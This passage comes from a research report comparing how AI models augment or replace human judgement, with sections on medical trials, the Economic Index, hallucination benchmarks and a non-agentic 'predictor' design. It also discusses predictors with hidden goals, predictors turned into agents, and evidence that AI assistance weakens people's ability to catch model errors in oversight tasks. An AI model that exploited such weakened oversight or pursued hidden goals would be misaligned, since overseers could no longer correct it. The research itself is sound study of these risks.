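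LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released a mathematical safety case for the design in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers, and teaches it to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". Under stated assumptions, training would be extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor with hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off unintended mistakes, or larger agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

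The design doesn't guarantee that people will check the system's answers. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which separate software proposes an action, such as installing a patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and fixed criteria determine whether the action goes ahead, needs more checks or human approval, or is blocked. If the criteria rarely call for human approval, people will make few of the decisions.

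A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result, and ask again. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes putting any agency the system needs into code that people can inspect and that the predictor can restrain. LawZero's current research includes agentic extensions of this kind.

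LawZero can afford to put safety first partly because donors fund it. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) put its funding at nearly $30 million. Bengio and colleagues largely agree with Gwern about the commercial pressure. They argue that competition between firms and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can stop this, which might be easier if a safer design could provide many of the same benefits.

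### How people use one company's models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes figures on how people use its models in a series called the Economic Index. A classifier labels conversations as automation or augmentation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. This includes conversations in which the user gives a single instruction, such as "translate this document", or a series of corrections, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. In March, Anthropic (2026) described augmentation as collaboration in which the AI complements the user's abilities.

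Anthropic's labels, automation and augmentation, don't match replacement and augmentation as this report defines them. Someone who reads a draft email and asks for a more casual one is judging the result, but Anthropic counts the conversation as automation. And it counts a collaborative conversation as augmentation even if the user ends up reasoning worse.

An early analysis by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues found 57% augmentation and 43% automation on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, according to a summary filed under Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026). In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up about half of chat use and 77% of business use through the API, which lets firms connect their own software to the model. The chat figures have changed little since then. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts augmentation at 52% of chat conversations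 in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. It also reports a sharp fall in API automation over those months, but links this to how workflows are classified, so behaviour may not have changed.

The chat figures may also miss a shift towards delegation. Anthropic's June report gives no new overall split, but it finds that people increasingly use Claude for long tasks that it does largely by itself, often in Cowork or Claude Code, a programming product. If people take the work they want to delegate to those products, the share of augmentation in chat could stay the same or even rise while they delegate more overall.

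The June report also contains the best evidence that design matters. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they did the same kinds of task. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

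Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models more often, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. But people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the product itself may account for less than 0.26 points.

Users were at least as involved when Claude helped with more valuable work. Anthropic compared conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations with those about the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, users took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like augmentation than displacement. But the company has a commercial interest in that reading, studies only people who use its products, and produced some of the measures by asking Claude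 questions about the transcripts (Anthropic, 2026).

### Whether competition pushes good tools towards replacement

Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who use AI agents unusually heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. The company produced more code per person and processed more contracts. It also filled a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior people, a share that fell from 27% to 9% according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

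Some of the results fit Gwern's argument closely. Business Today reports that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If nothing else changed, removing those waits would make sessions five times as fast, a strong reason to ask people fewer questions. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

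These employees still decide what the agents should do, but they probably don't judge every result. By the definition used here, the agents may already have replaced them for some outputs, even though the employees have kept their jobs and control more work than before. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise, which suggests they still expect people to make important decisions.

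Evidence from other firms is mixed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. That supports Brynjolfsson's claim that redesigning work is worth more than putting a machine into an existing step. But firms that prefer not to dismiss people would also hire less if they were gradually replacing workers with AI, and all the companies were Anthropic's customers.

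Incentives can change the decision to replace someone even if the model stays exactly the same. In the extended GDPval formula, *L* is the cost of a missed error, and a firm will count only the part of that cost it has to pay. Suppose that a missed error does harm worth ten times the cost of doing the task by hand, and that a reviewer catches 80% of bad outputs. The firm's thresholds then depend on how much of the harm falls on the firm and how much on its customers or the public:

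| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Using the model with review beats working alone above | Dropping review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 96% |
| Half | 59% | 92% |
| A fifth | 39% | 66% |

If the model is right 80% of the time, a firm that pays for all the harm from mistakes should keep its reviewer, while one that pays for only a fifth should drop her. Dropping her saves the second firm the equivalent of about 44 minutes of work per task, but the extra errors harm other people by the equivalent of more than eight hours of work. A competitor that kept its reviewer would have costs about 27% higher, which would put pressure on it to drop her too. This example is the strongest support for the fourth view, because whether the model helps the reviewer or replaces her here depends entirely on who pays for its mistakes.

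The tax incentives that concern Brynjolfsson have a much smaller effect on this decision. If a tax made the professional's time 25% more expensive without changing the cost of errors, a firm that paid for all the harm would drop review at 95.2% reliability instead of 96.3%. Taxes may still strongly affect which products companies develop, but the formula doesn't cover that.

A government could try to keep human judgement in a decision by requiring a person to sign off on it, but a firm could comply while giving that person only a few seconds per case. If the firm had to pay for the harm, it would have a reason to want a careful reviewer, though in this example only until the model's accuracy reached about 96%.

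## Whether people and models together beat the better of the two

If augmentation is only a stage on the way to replacement, people working with a model should start to do worse than the model alone once it is clearly better than they are. If the design of the collaboration matters more than the model's reliability, some ways of working together should still beat the model alone. Testing these claims requires experiments that score the person, the model and the pair on the same task.

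### The average over hundreds of comparisons

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for such experiments in work published between January 2020 and June 2023. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They used Hedges' *g* to put accuracy, error and quality on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

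People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever partner, the person or the AI, did better alone (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39 lower). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it, but better than only about 41% of the better partners working alone.

That average combines two opposite results. When the person was the stronger partner, the pair did 0.46 better than the person alone. When the AI was stronger, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, although people still did 0.74 better with its help than without it. The hotel reviews and bird pictures described earlier are one example of each.

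Results also varied by task. Pairs fell 0.27 short of the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but beat the better partner by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons covered creative tasks, and the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines an idea, which may need a person, with a lot of routine filling in, which a machine does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments assigned each partner its own part of the work in advance. Pairs in those three beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but the interval was too wide to rule out a loss.

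Comparing pairs with the better partner is slightly biased against pairs. Measured scores include some luck, and the higher of two scores is more likely to have benefited from it. Experimenters also learn which partner was better only after seeing the results. For someone who can't tell in advance which partner will be better, a pair that comes close to the better one could be a sensible choice.

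Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* suggests this may be because most of the experiments gave people no feedback. Where the AI explained its answers and people got no feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below the better partner. Where people got both explanations and feedback, pairs scored 0.30 above it, though this figure comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval runs from 0.18 below to 0.48 above. If the pattern is real, explanations become useful once people have seen which ones led to wrong answers.

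Most of the systems in these experiments predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss from combining people and systems, compared with the better of the two alone. Newer systems might have made better partners, or the smaller number of studies might have made the result more subject to chance.

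The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The results from October 2026 look much like the earlier ones:

| | Studies from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly older AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
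| Pair compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the larger loss in the last column doesn't show that pairs are getting worse. Leaving out eight unusual experiments also shrinks the loss to 0.20. A bigger problem is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI can't show whether the person improved on the model.

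Automation could also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model's decisions matched 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Pairs did better relative to both people alone and the better partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Generative AI was clearly better than people at making decisions but about equal to them at creating things, so the earlier contrast between deciding and creating may partly reflect which partner was stronger. The researchers tested many such features without adjusting for the number of tests, and they treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments.

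### Doctors with an AI system

Some of the most careful trials come from medicine, and several of them measured the AI alone. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, and an AI model that predicted what the images showed did better than 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see its predictions. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The predictions helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its prediction only when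 they were unsure.

That system only made predictions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that doctors could talk to. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

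The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two percentage points with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, using instructions that the researchers had refined beforehand. It attempted each case only three times, and its advantage over doctors without GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points. Even so, GPT-4 probably did much better than the doctors, and access to it hardly changed their scores.

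One explanation is that the doctors prompted the model badly. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts, but, as *Augmentation or erosion* notes, their trial didn't test why the model's advantage disappeared. Later evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* uses chat logs from two trials to sort doctors by how much of the case they gave the model. Some pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts or wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as they would into a search engine. No group scored higher than the others. Giving the model the whole case apparently isn't enough if the doctor then does little with the reply.

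Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same kind of cases and the same scoring, but changed how 70 clinicians worked with the model. Their version of GPT-4 made its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's, and wrote a summary that pointed out where the two disagreed and criticised both. Some clinicians saw the model's opinion first, and others wrote down their own answers before consulting it. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional sources alone, 85% when the model went first, and 82% when it went second. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

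This is good evidence that design matters, since a model of the same generation had been almost no help to the doctors in the earlier trial. But the pairs didn't beat the model, which scored 90% alone according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. The difference between the pairs and the model wasn't statistically significant with either figure. Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the model's assessment, which was meant to be independent, drifted towards the clinician's when the model could see her answers. If so, asking the person to answer first protects her independence but reduces the model's.

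*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Its 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, named up to three possible diagnoses for each case. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. Their final answers were right 57.5% of the time. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

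| | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

(The first two rows are scores for the quality of the reasoning, and the third is the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the top three.)

In the kidney trial, doctors corrected 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis. Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. So these doctors lost far more by trusting the model too little than by trusting it too much. The radiologists also trusted AI too little. People who answer general questions with a model's help often adopt its wrong suggestions, but specialists working in their own field seem more likely to reject right ones, at least while they still believe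 they know better.

The gain in the kidney trial may be partly due to its conditions. Doctors without AI had no reference sources, while those in the earlier trials did. Doctors in the AI group were also right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestions, well below the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they expected to revise. If so, comparing the two groups gives a better estimate of the AI's effect than measuring how much the AI group improved.

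Two other trials suggest that the benefit varies with the task and the form of the advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, a task with no single right answer. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear gain over working without the model, but accuracy depended heavily on the format of the advice.

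Training in how to use AI may also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors in a lower-middle-income country took a course on using AI. Those who then used a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. The gain was much larger than Goh and colleagues found, but the doctors also started from a lower level, which left more room for improvement.

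The gap between a model alone and a person using it can be even wider when the person has no medical training. When Bean and colleagues had members of the public use a model for medical questions, the model alone did far better than its users. Those users had to work out which symptoms to mention, which somebody had already done in the trials with doctors.

The results in the "model alone" column also depend partly on human judgement. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in their cases. Before the model scored 92%, somebody had examined each patient, ordered the tests and left out what didn't matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical research on language models in which the models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The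 trials show that doctors often add little to a model's reading of a finished case summary, but not that a hospital could do without the people who produce the summary.

### Chess as the long-run case

In chess, people have worked with programs long enough for the balance between the two to change. Gwern's account of advanced chess, described earlier, dates the change to around 2007, when human mistakes began to decide more and more games.

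That date is a judgement about how people lost games, not about when the best engine playing alone became as good as the best team. That could have happened later, because players may have lost some games through slips and won others through good preparation. It is probably safer to say that the human contribution shrank gradually than to name a year when it ended.

The likely reason, as with the ChatBench workers, is that a better partner makes fewer mistakes for the person to correct and more good choices for the person to spoil. If an engine's bad moves fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and its human partner still notices a tenth of them, she has to spoil good moves only a tenth as often as before for her corrections to still offset the harm.

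Chess is also an unusually favourable case for replacement, because the engine has the whole position, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A chess player has no extra information like a physician's knowledge of how a patient walked into the room. Where people do have such information, they may keep improving on the model's answers for much longer.

### When a gain can be guaranteed

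A person and a model together can beat the better of the two only if they make different mistakes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask how different the mistakes must be when the person doesn't know how good the model is. This is common, because models change often and people use them for questions whose answers nobody knows yet. For example, a scientist can easily collect a model's predictions for 100 experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out how many were right.

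In the basic model, a person and an AI each estimate some quantity, and each estimate is the truth plus some error. The person knows how accurate she is and how often the two estimates agree, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. She wants a way of using the AI's estimates that never does worse on average than ignoring them, however good or bad the AI is within the range she considers possible, and does better in at least some of those cases.

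The answer depends on covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together and is negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Let δ be the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and γ the highest she considers possible between the AI's errors and her own. For estimates scored by squared error, Byun and Wilder prove that she can guarantee a gain exactly when

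γ < δ × *e*

where *e* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is error. If the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, or tend to go the opposite way, γ is zero or less, and any AI that she knows to be at least slightly informative will do. If the errors tend to go the same way, the condition is harder to meet. Suppose δ is 0.5. Someone whose estimates are 40% error can guarantee a gain as long as γ is below 0.20, but someone whose estimates are only 10% error needs it to be below 0.05. The more skilled the person is, the less her errors can resemble the AI's before the guarantee disappears.

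A person who knew exactly how good the model was could benefit from almost any new information it had. The difficulty comes mainly from not knowing how good it is, and a track record of its answers on similar questions would remove much of that difficulty.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with those of language models on real forecasting questions and social science results. The errors were positively correlated, so people and models tended to be wrong in the same direction. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation considerably but did not consistently eliminate it. This makes it harder for people and models to benefit from working together on forecasts than their similar accuracy might suggest. Like Amin and colleagues, Byun and Wilder want developers to train models to add to what people already know.

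This doesn't prove that people and models can't work well together, for two reasons. A person may gain from a model without any guarantee, just as most people gain from a doctor whose success rate they have never seen. And the guarantee covers only whether she does better than she would alone, not whether she also does better than the model.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, from October 2026, covers that step for yes-or-no decisions. It records whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right, which gives eight possible combinations. Suppose the person always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it. The paper's definitions then imply that the pair beats the AI if she overrules more of its wrong answers than right ones, and that the pair beats the person alone if the AI's answers lead her to change more wrong answers than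 right ones.

Of the lawyer's 100 contracts, only she was right on 14 and only the model was right on 24. If she keeps her answer on ten of the 14 and adopts the model's on 18 of the 24, she corrects ten of the model's mistakes and rejects six of its right answers, so the pair scores 84 and beats the model's 80. The doctors in the kidney trial could not have outscored GPT-5, because they failed to adopt 93 of its right diagnoses and had only 69 right first answers of their own to offset them.

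The paper applies its conditions to seven sets of clinical data and finds a "dominance trap," in which clinicians intervened less when the AI was much more accurate than they were, and so caught fewer of its mistakes. But some pairs of clinician and AI did better than either alone, even though the clinicians showed automation bias, because the two tended to be wrong about different cases. A workplace may therefore gain more from choosing a model whose mistakes differ from its staff's than from trying to make its staff perfectly rational.

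### What help does to people's corrections

People may make different mistakes from a model's, but lose that advantage when they read the model's answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether a model is being deceptive, whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe, or whether a statement is true. They chose sets of questions on which the models they first tried were right less than 70% of the time, so that both people and models could contribute.

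Without help, committees of three people, taking the most common answer, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always chose the better answer would have scored 78.0%. People were also more useful partners for a model than a second model was. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model.

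Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini broke the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall, the committees' accuracy hardly moved, to 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. The stability hid a large change in which questions they got right:

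| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right when Sonnet was wrong (three possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Committee right when Gemini was wrong (question in parts) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the models were right, the committees did better with help, by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. So people's answers moved towards the model's, whether or not it was right. The help left people about as accurate as before but less useful as a check on the model. By the paper's figures, the share of questions on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and even a perfect choice between their answers and Sonnet's would have scored about 72% instead of 78%.

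The harm was clearest on detailed plans that were unsafe, where a missed error would matter most. Accuracy on these plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% and 84.9% with it. People also made little use of the alternatives they saw. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other two was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about values. They did so even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

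Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so something other than the help may have caused part of the difference. The models that helped people also couldn't search the web, while the versions tested alone could for factual questions. This may help explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26.3 points when people saw three possible answers. On another set of questions, about treating groups of people fairly, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

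Another approach is to collect the person's and the model's answers separately and have a program choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the model. The programs rarely identified when the human answer was better. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever*, there is good evidence elsewhere that statistical combinations of independent judgements beat both sources, so the method can work, but it probably depends on confidence measures that weren't available from these models for these tasks.

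This evidence favours the view that helping people is a stage on the way to replacing them, but only for some work. Models usually help people, but a person and a model together less often outperform the better of the two. When they do, the person has generally been the stronger partner, or the two have done different parts of the job. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a summary of medical research, concludes that doctors with a model did not always outperform the model alone. A meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that pairs outperformed both the person alone and the model alone less often than expected.

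Even when an AI is more accurate overall, Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent a few very serious errors. Working with AI may also save people time without making them more accurate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised trial in which people who worked with AI to find cancer patients eligible for clinical trials were as accurate as people who read the records by hand, and took much less time.

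## How fast factual errors are falling

Most of the experiments described so far used models that are at least a year old. If newer models make far fewer factual errors, they are probably more useful than those experiments suggest, and they may also be closer to the point where a person's changes make the models' answers worse. How quickly errors fall depends partly on their causes, because better training removes some kinds of error more easily than others.

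### Why models state falsehoods

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the later training rewards models for guessing when they don't know.

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern in other people's birthdays lets it work out a stranger's. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

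They make the argument precise by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose that half of a set of statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A model can sort them by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

where *m* is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, *V* is the number of acceptable responses, *E* is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match its training text. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so *V*/*E* is tiny, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. That leaves 2*m*, so a model that can't recognise true birthdays will also write false ones.

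The theory also gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate how likely the next one is to be new. The estimate suggests that errors will be most common on obscure facts, which users are least likely to know.

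Better models can avoid other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells out the word and correctly counts one. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text, and later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions.

Later training could also teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because developers want high scores on popular tests, and nine of the ten tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On those tests, guessing a birthday scores better on average than saying "I don't know", because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They also show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training.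 This fits their argument, although further training changes many things at once.

### A scoring rule that rewards doubt

Their remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in each question and grade accordingly. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

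if it answers. Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a confidence level of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 9, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of −1, so the model should decline. Ordinary grading sets *t* at zero, and then a guess can never do worse than a blank.

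A user can apply the same rule to her own work. If a false precedent would hurt the lawyer nine times as much as a true one would help her, she should want the model to name a precedent only when its confidence is above 90%.

The choice of scoring method can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The earlier model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The later one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

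### Errors with search and errors in long answers

Published error rates are often hard to compare because they measure different things. Some tests count wrong answers to single questions answered from memory. Others let the model search the web, and still others count false claims in long answers.

Web search prevents many factual errors, but it works better on some kinds than others. HalluHard, a test from February 2026, has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from about 60% to 30%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, from 38.6% to 7%.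 The rate at which its sources failed to support its claims fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

A reader can tell in seconds that a source is invented, but has to read a real one to learn that it doesn't support the claim. If the easily checked errors disappear first, readers will catch a smaller share of those that remain, so the benefit of a lower error rate will be smaller than it looks.

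Small error rates add up in long answers. If a model gets each claim right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a report with 50 claims has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of containing no errors. The table gives the chance of an error-free report at three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
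| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The errors are probably not independent. Zhang, Press and colleagues (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023) found that models that had given a wrong answer went on to make more false claims to justify it, though GPT-4 could identify 87% of its own mistakes when asked about them separately. If errors come in groups, more reports will have none at the same average error rate, but the rest will have more errors each. For example, if 1% of claims are false and false claims always come in groups of five, about 90% of 50-claim reports would have no errors, and most of the rest would have five. A reader who finds one mistake would have good reason to check the claims that depend on it.

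HalluHard also suggests that more reasoning doesn't always help with long answers. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

### A year of results from memory

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, is one of the few tests with comparable results over a whole year. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and is meant to choose facts that only an expert would know. Models answer without search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers.

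The main score is the number of right answers per 100 questions minus the number of wrong ones. This is Kalai's rule with a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%. Most of the figures in the table below come from subtracting the score from the accuracy, which gives the number of wrong answers.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong |
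|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 56% |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 46% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 5 | 43% |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 29% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 26% |
| November 2026, new version | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |
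| November 2026, new version | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |

(Figures are per 100 questions, and rounding makes the last row add up to 101.)

The first two rows use figures from Jackson and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and its accuracy comes from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The spring figures come from Artificial Analysis, and the September figures come from its page *AA-Omniscience*.

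In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 44. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so it gave at most about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model in November 2025, gave about 41, so the leading model's wrong answers on this test fell by about half in ten months.

Much of the improvement came from models declining to answer more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro by this measure, but gave about half as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April but gave 37 wrong answers, because it rarely declined to answer. In March, a weaker model, xAI's Grok 4.20, set a record for not inventing answers, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will decline a question it can't answer correctly.

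Artificial Analysis updated its AA-Omniscience benchmark in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at the start of November with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave even fewer wrong answers than Carbon, between two and five per 100 questions, but it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

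The last two estimates use Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Argon's rate was 4% and Carbon's was 11%, but Carbon was wrong on only about 5% of all questions. A model can have a very low rate while knowing very little. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

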